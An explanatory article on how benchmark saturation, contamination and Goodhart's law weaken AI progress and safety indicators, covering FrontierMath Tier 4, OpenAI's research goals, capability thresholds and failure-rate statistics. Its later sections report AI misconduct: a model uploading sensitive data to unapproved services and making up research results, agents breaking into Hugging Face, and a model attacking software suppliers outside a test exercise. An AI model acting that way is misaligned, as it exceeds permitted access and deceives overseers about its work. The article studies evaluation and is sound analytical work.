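# Setting measurable progress indicators for frontier AI models, and how benchmark saturation undermines them

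## What a progress indicator is and how a benchmark produces one

A progress indicator for an AI model is a measure, fixed in advance, for judging whether capability or safety has advanced. Companies call this a key performance indicator (KPI). Developers consult such indicators before releasing a model, funders before renewing a programme, and governments before restricting a technology. Most indicators for AI are based on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, or items, with a scoring rule. People can use it to compare models only while its scores distinguish between them and reflect their ability. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, that period has become short. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds and runs benchmarks, one speaker estimates that it lasts months for most tests and a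 year or two for the very good ones.

Epoch AI's own FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted about that long. It opened in July 2025 with 50 research-level mathematics problems, and the best model at the time scored about 5%. Suppose a funder had set a target that month for some model to reach 90%. The target would have looked remote, since Epoch AI wrote that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. By September 2026 models had met it. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), reports scores of 90.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and adds that Epoch AI now calls the tier saturated. It is less obvious what the funder would have learned, because that depends on how the benchmark produces the percentage.

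### From one problem to a percentage

To write a Tier 4 problem, a professor or postdoctoral researcher works for some weeks on a small piece of research in their own field, then turns the result into a question that a computer can mark. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) requires every problem in the wider benchmark to be new and unpublished. The answer must be an integer or another mathematical object that a script can verify, and the chance of guessing it should be below 1%.

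The model receives the problem in a prompt, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reproduces in full. The prompt gives the question and the required type of answer, lists the tools, and states that a wrong answer and a missing answer both earn zero. The harness, which many evaluators call a scaffold, is the software that supplies the model with tools, memory and limits during a test. Here the model can reason at length and run Python code for up to 30 seconds a call. It has a budget of 1,000,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the harness forces it to submit an answer at 660,000.

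The model submits a short Python function. The grader runs the function, checks what it returns, and awards one point or none. Two of the 43 problems in the current version are public, and Epoch AI normally reports scores on the other 41, so each of those is worth about 2.4 percentage points. Astra's 97.6% fits 40 correct answers out of 41. Claude Fable 5's 90.2% fits 37, the smallest number that clears a 90% target, since 36 would give 87.8%.

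Every stage of this process can change the result even when the model stays the same. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* has several examples. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold because models kept running out. In January 2026 it found a fault in the grader for one problem and gave five configurations of OpenAI models credit for correct answers that had been marked wrong. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% in a run where three of the 48 problems failed on connection errors, even after at least ten retries, and were counted as wrong. If it had solved all three, it would have scored 25%.

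The harness usually matters more than any of these. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. In 2025, a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* complained that OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of 32% for its model o3-mini, while Epoch AI reported 11%. Epoch AI has said that such gaps might arise because OpenAI used a stronger harness, more computation per problem, or a different subset of the problems. None of these reasons concerns what the model knows, so a score is incomplete without its harness, budget and version.

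### What gives the percentage a meaning

A reader also needs fixed points to compare the number with, the lowest of which is the baseline. One kind of baseline is the score that guessing would earn, which is close to zero on FrontierMath and 25% on a test with four choices per question. Another is the score at the start of the period, which can be unclear. 量子位 gives the best score at launch as about 5%, while Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3%, or three problems out of 48. The two figures differ by less than one problem, but a target to "double the baseline" would mean about 10% under the first and 12.6% under the second.

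The ceiling is the highest score a benchmark can validly give. It falls below 100% when some questions are faulty, because a model that reasons correctly will miss a question whose answer key is wrong. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the error rate of the wider FrontierMath set at about 5%, and Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later assumed 10% to be cautious. Both estimates were far too low. After a 2026 audit, Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, and its *Included benchmarks* puts the error rate of the original Tier 4 at 40%.

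So no model could have validly scored above roughly 60% on the original test, which was the version in use when the funder set the 90% target. Models reached 90% on a corrected version with the same name and fewer problems. The funder would have to decide whether that counts, because a target that names only "FrontierMath Tier 4" doesn't specify the version.

When Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, it rescales each score so that guessing maps to 0 and the ceiling to 1. If *s* is the raw score, *g* the guessing level and *c* the ceiling, a linear rescaling gives

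(*s* − *g*) / (*c* − *g*).

GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 38% on the original Tier 4. With *g* near 0 and *c* near 0.6, that is about 63% of what a model could validly earn. Anyone who read 38% as the share of the test completed overestimated how much remained.

Human performance is another reference point, but an imprecise one for Tier 4. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Participants in the project told Research in Poland (2025) that no mathematician could solve all 50 Tier 4 problems. That is an expert opinion about breadth, and it doesn't provide a human score to compare with the model's. A model that scores 90% probably covers more branches of mathematics than any one person, but the funder learns little from that score about how the model compares with a specialist in a single branch.

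Finally, the held-out set is the items or answers that the test's owner keeps from the public and from developers. It matters for FrontierMath because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to part of it. For the original Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 non-public problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. If access had inflated the scores, OpenAI's models should have done better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro instead solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not, though with so few problems the difference is not statistically significant.

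Astra's overall score is high enough to imply a high score on the withheld problems alone. Suppose it missed one problem of 41, and the 20 withheld problems stayed withheld. Even if all seven removed problems came from those 20, Astra solved at least 12 of the remaining 13, or 92%.

Meeting the target would therefore have shown that a model with Python, a large token budget and no human help can find the right final answer to nearly all of a small set of very hard problems, probably including some its developer had never seen. It would have shown less about how the model found those answers. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. By contrast, Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but Astra's solution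 came close to his own.

The funder also could not have concluded that AI can now do a mathematician's research. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. A system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Astra scored 3%. Astra's lead in mathematics also does not carry over to other fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, finds Astra ahead of every other model in mathematics but behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software benchmarks.

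### Four uses of an indicator

The funder in this example wanted to know whether the field was advancing. Other people would use the same 90% for other purposes, and a test that suits one purpose can fail another. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is joint guidance for evaluators from nine countries and the European Union. It starts from the premise that an evaluation's purpose shapes every later decision, from the choice of benchmark to how evaluators report the results.

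To track a trend, a benchmark should keep the same items, harness and budget for years, and its scale should leave room at the top for future models. Tier 4 did poorly on both counts. Scores rose from 5% in 2025 to 97.6% in 2026, which leaves little room for further gains. Over the same period, the token budget increased tenfold and the problem set was revised, so part of the rise may come from changes to the test. Epoch AI reran a selection of strong recent models after it raised the budget, which is the right fix but expensive.

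Comparing models at a single date requires resolution, which means the test needs many items near the models' level. Every model must also face the same conditions. The benchmark needs little history, so one that is six weeks old will do. FrontierMath Tier 4 no longer offers much resolution at the top, where three problems separate Claude Fable 5 from Astra. Even runs with equal scores can solve different problems. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved six problems, but not all the same six.

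An indicator can also trigger a decision, for example when a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model passes a stated level. Such a threshold indicator has to be accurate at that level, but its accuracy elsewhere on the scale matters little. It also needs strong construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is claimed to measure. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that claims about AI capabilities often do not match what the benchmark measures. When the danger is missing a capability, the evaluator should look for the best performance the model can give, which conflicts with fair comparison. Epoch AI considers a standard harness usually enough for comparing models, but recommends leading commercial tools for finding out what the best models can do. The same model can therefore pass a threshold in one sound run and fall short of it in another.

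Judging a grant or a team requires knowing how much of the gain came from the people under review. Suppose a grant had paid a team in July 2025 to build a mathematics assistant on top of a commercial model, with a goal of 90% on Tier 4. By September 2026 the team could have met that goal just by switching to a newer model. A fair indicator for the team would compare its assistant with the bare model underneath, on the same date and with the same budget. It would also need items the team could not see, because the team gains directly from a higher score.

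### Saturation and contamination

Saturation is one of two faults that can spoil an indicator for any of these uses. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the ceiling and their scores no longer reliably distinguish them. Saturation depends on the models as much as on the test, so a benchmark that is saturated for frontier models may still rank weaker models well.

A benchmark is contaminated when a model was trained on test items, answers or close variants of them, or can look them up during the test. A contaminated score reflects both ability and recall, and readers cannot tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

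As a benchmark saturates, its scores remain true but carry less information about how far a model's capability extends. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a toy model that estimates an AI model's general capability on Epoch AI's index from its Tier 4 score. A score of 50% gives an estimate of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% gives 176, give or take 4. The second estimate is less precise because the curve that links capability to score is S-shaped and flattens near the top. The slope of a standard S-curve is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score as a fraction. This product is 0.25 at the midpoint and about 0.05 at 95%, so the same noise in the score covers about five times as wide a range of capability. The toy model is very simple and its exact values deserve little trust, but any curve that levels off near a ceiling loses precision there in the same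 way.

Contamination makes a score misleading without making it look less precise. A model that has seen a third of the items may score 45% where its ability would earn 25%, and it will seem to beat a better model that scores 40%. Both scores are well below the ceiling, so contamination can make a benchmark misleading long before it saturates. Models can also saturate an uncontaminated test by becoming good at what it measures. Tier 4 seems to be mostly a case of this, given the results on the withheld problems. A saturated test needs harder items, whereas a contaminated one needs items that the model has not seen.

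### Goodhart's law

Both faults can arise even when nobody cares about the score, but a target adds a further problem by giving people a reason to raise it. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar general form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. This happens to AI benchmarks in two ways.

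Without cheating, a developer can often raise a benchmark score faster than the ability it stands in for, for instance by training on problems in the same style or by tuning the harness to the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that automatic grading already encourages evaluators to test skills a machine can mark. FrontierMath's problems, for example, end in a checkable answer because a script cannot easily judge an argument in prose. Training a model for Tier 4 therefore means training it to produce correct answers, which may or may not improve its proofs.

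The other route is to select the best of many noisy results, which requires no change to the model. Epoch AI ran an open model, gpt-oss, on a science test of 198 questions with different prompts and settings. Its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain. A developer who tries all the settings and publishes the top score may gain several points from luck, and the gain grows with the number of attempts. If ten models each have an even chance of solving each of 41 problems, their scores will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the best of the ten will average about 62%. Repeated runs of one real model vary less than this, because it solves some problems nearly every time and others never, but picking the best run still biases the score upward. Pooled claims have the same bias. The statement that AI has now solved every Tier 4 problem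 counts any success by any model in any run, so it can be true even if no single model has solved them all.

The two routes call for different checks. If a team picked a lucky result, a fresh run of the same model in the same configuration will usually score lower. A fresh run does not expose an optimised proxy, because the model really does score that well on that test. To detect an optimised proxy, the evaluator needs a different test of the same ability that the team did not have in mind while it worked.

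## How developers and funders choose capability indicators

People often choose an indicator by looking through the available benchmarks for one that sounds relevant. The result is a precise answer to the question that the benchmark's authors had in mind, which may not be the question at hand. It is safer to start from the decision and choose the test late:

1. Name the decision: who will do what differently, and when.
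2. State the claim about the model that would settle it.
3. Name the ability in that claim, and note what the claim leaves out.
4. Choose a test of that ability.
5. Write down the results the test could give, and check that they would lead to different decisions.

People inside AI companies ask whether a model can do a researcher's job, but no test can answer that question as posed, because the job contains many kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a taxonomy by Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing studies, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. A model could be excellent at one of these, such as building code and datasets, and still be useless at another, such as deciding what to work on.

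An evaluator first needs to know which decision an indicator will inform. Suppose a developer must decide whether to let a new model run research projects on its internal systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has published a template policy called *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, which sets demanding conditions for a model that can automate AI research. The developer would need security that keeps state hackers from stealing the model, a published plan for keeping alignment techniques in step with capabilities, and a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the model will not cause unacceptable outcomes such as sabotaging safety research. The head of security must decide whether to meet those conditions now or wait for the next model.

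This claim would settle her choice: "Given a research question and the tools our staff use, the model can finish a project that would take a researcher a week, without anyone stepping in." The claim covers carrying a project from question to result but not choosing which questions to pursue, so a good test result would not show that the model could direct a research programme.

She could test the model on 30 projects that staff recently finished and never published. The model gets each project's opening question, the same computing budget, and the code as it stood on the day the project began, so it cannot look up the answer. Two researchers from other teams read each write-up without knowing whether a person or the model produced it. They judge whether the result is correct and whether they would build on it. An ordinary coding benchmark would cost far less, but it would mostly cover the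 building phase.

Before the run, she writes down that she will buy the stronger security only if at least ten of the 30 projects are acceptable. If she would buy it even with zero acceptable projects, because a better model is due in three months, the test cannot change her decision and she should not pay to run it.

The claim also determines which kind of test is suitable. METR's template is mainly for ruling capabilities out, so it favours tasks that any model with the dangerous capability could do. A model that cannot write working code cannot automate AI research, so failing a coding test rules that capability out, provided the evaluators made a serious effort to elicit the model's best performance. Passing is not enough to show that a model can automate research, since many models can code without being able to do research. Showing that requires tasks so close to the real work that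 success is hard to explain any other way. It therefore makes sense to start with the coding test, which takes fewer resources, and run the 30 projects only if the model passes.

### Whether the test measures the ability

The weak point in this procedure is construct validity, or whether the chosen test measures the intended ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. Its worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Bean, Kearns and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics. Its scores become misleading when people treat them as evidence of logical reasoning in general, which the problems sample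 only narrowly.

To find out how often benchmark designers address such gaps, the team searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by the AI model GPT-4o mini cut those to 522. Reviewers with relevant expertise then read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine experts used a shared list of questions to code the benchmarks' definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

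Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so about four in ten papers had a definition that most specialists would accept. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their items only from datasets that were easy to obtain. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% gave any evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure.

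These counts describe only what authors wrote down. A benchmark can be valid even if nobody argued that it was, and the arguments in a paper can be weak. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most important ones for frontier models. Still, it gives anyone choosing indicators good reason not to assume that a benchmark's designer has already checked its validity.

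Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the phenomenon, measure only that, sample items representatively, admit the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Sampling matters because a score may not generalise beyond the kind of items tested. AIME, an American school mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a model's score is a poor predictor of how it handles large numbers. Format requirements make it hard to measure only the phenomenon. In the 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed that require answers in a particular format, a model that reasons correctly but formats badly will lose marks.

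An evaluator can also check validity from the scores themselves. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two criteria from psychology. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other, which psychologists call convergent validity, and they should agree less with tests of other abilities, which is discriminant validity. The simplest model of this treats the score of model *i* on benchmark *j* as

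*x*ᵢⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*f*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where *f* is the hidden ability, *λ* is how strongly the benchmark reflects it, and *e* is everything else, including luck and quirks of the items. If FrontierMath and AIME both reflect mathematical reasoning, models with a high *f* should do well on both. If FrontierMath scores followed a reading test just as closely, they would be weak evidence of anything specifically mathematical. Agreement between tests is not proof either. Two benchmarks can agree because models trained on leaked answers to both, in which case the shared signal is partly in *e*.

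### OpenAI's dated research goals

Developers do not always start from a benchmark. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. These progress indicators are job titles, so whether OpenAI meets them depends on how it defines the jobs.

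OpenAI's definition of the intern was loose at first. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes it as a system that would significantly accelerate human research. By March 2026 the definition was more concrete, and Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, describes an intern that handles tasks that would take a person a few days. OpenAI used a similar definition when it announced on 6 September that it had reached the goal, describing the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

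The length of the tasks was public six months before the deadline, which counts in OpenAI's favour. But the definition gives no success rate, so a system that finishes one three-day task in ten fits the wording as well as one that finishes nine. The definition also doesn't limit how much direction a person may give. OpenAI reports that over half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. The phrase "human direction" allows this, but anyone who pictured an intern working alone for days would judge the goal unmet.

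OpenAI also assessed its own results. An automated classifier estimated how often agents succeeded at tasks that researchers had given them, and the published success rates exclude cases with an uncertain outcome. If failures are harder to classify than successes, this exclusion inflates the rates. OpenAI is fairly open about such problems, calling its measurements preliminary and noting that the easiest indicators to collect, such as the amount of code, are hard to relate to research progress. Its post also includes figures on agent use and numbers of experiments, which are relevant to how much research has sped up but are weak evidence of whether the intern exists.

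OpenAI has changed the wording of its 2028 goal. In October 2025 it planned a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wrote that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems "in tandem with our own researchers". The Decoder, in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, interprets this as a retreat and leaves open whether the reasons are technical or social. In September OpenAI again wrote of an automated AI researcher, but one that works under human supervision. If AI systems did 40% of OpenAI's research alongside its staff in March 2028, the company would probably meet the June version of the goal but miss the original.

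### Capability levels that trigger safeguards

OpenAI designed its other main set of capability indicators to guide deployment decisions. Its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, sets thresholds for when a model becomes capable enough to pose a risk of severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model without sufficient safeguards. The framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Because the risk has to be measurable, the framework could leave out a serious danger that nobody knows how to test for.

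Each category has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model at High needs security controls, plus safeguards against misuse if OpenAI deploys it externally. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at Critical. A threshold without a planned response fails the last step of the procedure, because nobody knows in advance what a positive result will change.

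In August 2026, while testing its model Astra, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold. The company describes this level as the ability, given the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Test scores inform that judgement, but somebody still has to decide what counts as "many" and "well-protected".

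OpenAI used two standards of proof, and the weaker finding, that it could not rule the capability out, was enough to restrict Astra to higher-security research environments from 7 August. That is sensible when missing a dangerous capability does more harm than a false alarm. The indicator changed OpenAI's behaviour. In the following week, the computing power it allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by a further 59.2%. But allocation to its other models rose and made up about 85% of the drop, so the threshold affected which models OpenAI worked on and left the total amount of work almost unchanged. Slowing development overall would have required a different rule.

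In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and Astra neared the Critical level. Readers can compare a capability level across years only if the developer keeps the old wording available and explains each change.

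METR's template for smaller developers relies much more on numbers. A developer whose models trail the frontier picks a handful of benchmarks that are cheap to run and sets a maximum score for each. Light precautions are enough while its model stays below every limit. Once the model exceeds any limit, a named team notifies the chief executive and an outside auditor, and the full evaluations begin. The template leaves the limits blank but lists reference scores to help developers set them, such as 79% for human experts and 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview on a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols.

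Several of these benchmarks no longer separate the best models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, o1 already scored 91.8%. The benchmarks can still work as an alarm for weaker models, because the alarm threshold is well below the maximum score. Letting any one benchmark trigger the alarm makes false alarms more likely. If each of five benchmarks had an independent 10% chance of tripping by accident, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The developer must then do a round of thorough testing, which METR evidently considers acceptable in return for missing fewer dangerous models.

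### Perplexity as a shared threshold

All these thresholds belong to single companies. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a common one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If *q*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

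log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ log *q*ᵢ.

A lower value means better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on held-out data from OpenAI's internal code. If these are natural logarithms per token, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematics problems that the company had been giving them at about 0.76, or 47% by the same calculation. Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

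Perplexity is attractive after a year in which hard benchmarks saturated, because it takes little compute to calculate and changes smoothly. It is much less clear how well it measures capability. Pachocki concedes that it does not map directly onto tasks, and that letting a model reason at length raises its capability without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one tracking measure among others, and describes it as essentially the loss from pretraining, the first stage of training. Two systems with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

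*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model, because it also rewards confidence. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on each of ten yes-or-no questions. It gets all ten right, with a log-perplexity of 0.51. A second model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on nine questions and 0.2 on the last. It gets one wrong but scores better, with a lower log-perplexity of 0.21.

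PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a practical objection from Microsoft's AI chief that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. It also notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommended perplexity "alongside other evaluations", which is easier to defend. The proposal currently links perplexity scores to decisions through one company's observation that certain abilities appeared as its own score fell.

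### What funders pay for

A funder can choose among existing indicators or pay someone to build better ones. In 2025 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy called for proposals to improve capability evaluations, with typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. It wanted better evaluations because many developers had made if-then commitments, which tie a decision such as pausing training to a threshold indicator. These commitments depend on good tests, and Open Philanthropy did not think the tests were ready.

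Open Philanthropy found three faults in the existing tests for catastrophic risks. Some were already saturated or close to it. On LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat human performance in two of five categories. Others measured only a precursor of the danger. Cybench, for example, consists of hacking exercises and does not directly test whether a model can discover the most valuable unknown security flaws. Finally, a good score could not establish that a model posed a risk, although a poor score could help to rule one out. Open Philanthropy also worried that researchers know too little about how capabilities grow and relate to one another, and that outside evaluators struggle to get access to models.

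Its requirements for new benchmarks address these faults. Applicants had to tie each task to a plausible route to catastrophe, preferably to a step that is hard to avoid. The tasks had to test agents, meaning systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision. A high score had to require the model to find and chain together the necessary subtasks by itself, because a model that can do each step when told to may still be unable to complete the whole task. The tasks should challenge world-class experts and probably take them days or more. Applicants also had to keep a private test set, measure the difference between public and private scores, and document the setup.

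These demands conflict. Tasks that take an expert days are expensive to write and check, so a benchmark of them will tend to be small and its scores noisy. Open Philanthropy's preference for graded scores over pass or fail helps, because recording partial progress gives more information per task. Even difficult tasks delay saturation only for a limited time. The call cites FrontierMath, on which the best score had risen from under 2% at its release to the 25% that OpenAI reported for its o3 model.

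Public funders sometimes offer prizes for achieving a specific result. In 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle finished a desert course of about 142 miles fastest, within ten hours. No vehicle covered even eight miles, so DARPA did not award the prize. It doubled the prize for a second race in 2005, in which five vehicles finished a similar course. The metric was hard to dispute and the consequence of missing it was clear. But a pass-or-fail measure would have given every 2004 entrant the same score, and only the distance covered showed which teams were closest to finishing.

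Regulators use indicators too. An article of the EU AI Act lets benchmarks count towards classifying a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) lists this classification among the high-stakes decisions that benchmarks drive.

### Numbers and written judgements

Most of these indicators combine scores with someone's judgement, and the two have different strengths. Among the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least some of the scoring and only 13.0% used human ratings. Automatic marking is common because it costs almost nothing once the items exist, so an evaluator can repeat the test on every new model and notice a change of a few points. But a score doesn't capture anything outside the scoring rule. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 Pro apparently took a shortcut through an old preprint and earned the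 same point it would have earned for a full derivation.

A person who reads the work can notice a shortcut, a lucky guess or a correct result that no one would use, but reading takes time. If two judges each spend half a day on each of the 30 research projects in the earlier example, each model takes 30 person-days to evaluate. Judges also disagree, change their standards and may have an interest in the outcome.

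A written rubric partly solves this problem. It describes each grade in terms that another reader could apply, such as "the result holds when a colleague reruns the code" rather than "good research". The evaluator fixes the rubric before seeing any output, has at least two people grade independently, and publishes how often they agreed. Bean and colleagues reported agreement for their own review. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a question with two possible answers, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. Even experts with a shared list of questions differed fairly often, which gives readers reason to treat small differences in the review's percentages with care.

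Outsiders also need to know who made the judgement and for whom they work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The dispute would matter less if the framework named the people who decide whether a model has reached Critical. For the 2028 goal, OpenAI could likewise settle now which wording it will use, which projects count, and which outside researchers will grade them.

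## How to choose safety indicators

A developer can demonstrate a capability with one successful run, such as a proof of an open conjecture, however many earlier attempts failed. Safety claims are harder to support because they are usually predictions that something will almost never happen. A developer who claims that a model won't leak customers' data is predicting how it will behave in far more uses than anyone can test. The main evidence is a series of trials in which nothing went wrong, which proves less than most people expect.

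### What a clean test result shows

Suppose an evaluator runs 300 trials and sees no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because a model that fails rarely will often get through 300 trials by luck. If the failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

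(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The absence of failures is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%, or about 10,000 failures over a million similar uses. The upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so an evaluator who wants to claim fewer than one failure per million uses needs about three million trials without a failure.

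Failures are often rare enough for a small test to miss. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a serious misbehaviour rate of 0.251%, or about 1 in 400, on coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees. The misbehaviour included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. At that rate, a test of 300 tasks would find no serious misbehaviour 47% of the time. For an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy. About 466 outputs per million would then violate the policy, and a test of 300 outputs would find no violations 87% of the time.

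Developers can set a better target for a safety indicator by starting from the amount of harm they can tolerate. If a developer expects ten million uses and can tolerate 100 failures of a certain kind, the failure rate must be no higher than 1 in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, and the developer needs about 470,000 trials in total with no further failures. Few developers can run this many trials for every kind of harm, so they have to decide which failures are serious enough to justify them.

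The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. OpenAI tries to ensure this by replaying real conversations from an older model and letting the new model respond. But attackers don't pick requests at random, and someone who spends a week looking for a phrasing that makes a model misbehave may find one even if the average failure rate is tiny.

### Four kinds of safety indicator

A **behaviour rate** is the share of trials in which a model does a specified unwanted thing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, put OpenAI's models in simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often they attacked software suppliers that were outside the exercise. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives rates of 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI ran fewer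 tests on GPT-5.5, so its zero is less certain. If there had been 30 runs, for example, a result of zero would still be consistent with a true rate of almost 10%.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares Astra and Sol in a different setting and reports the opposite ranking. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Both results can be true, because AISI tested Astra before release, without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and on exercises that gave it a reason to attack, which most coding tasks do not. A behaviour rate therefore depends on the setting as well as the model, and an indicator defined only as "misalignment rate" leaves the developer free to choose the setting.

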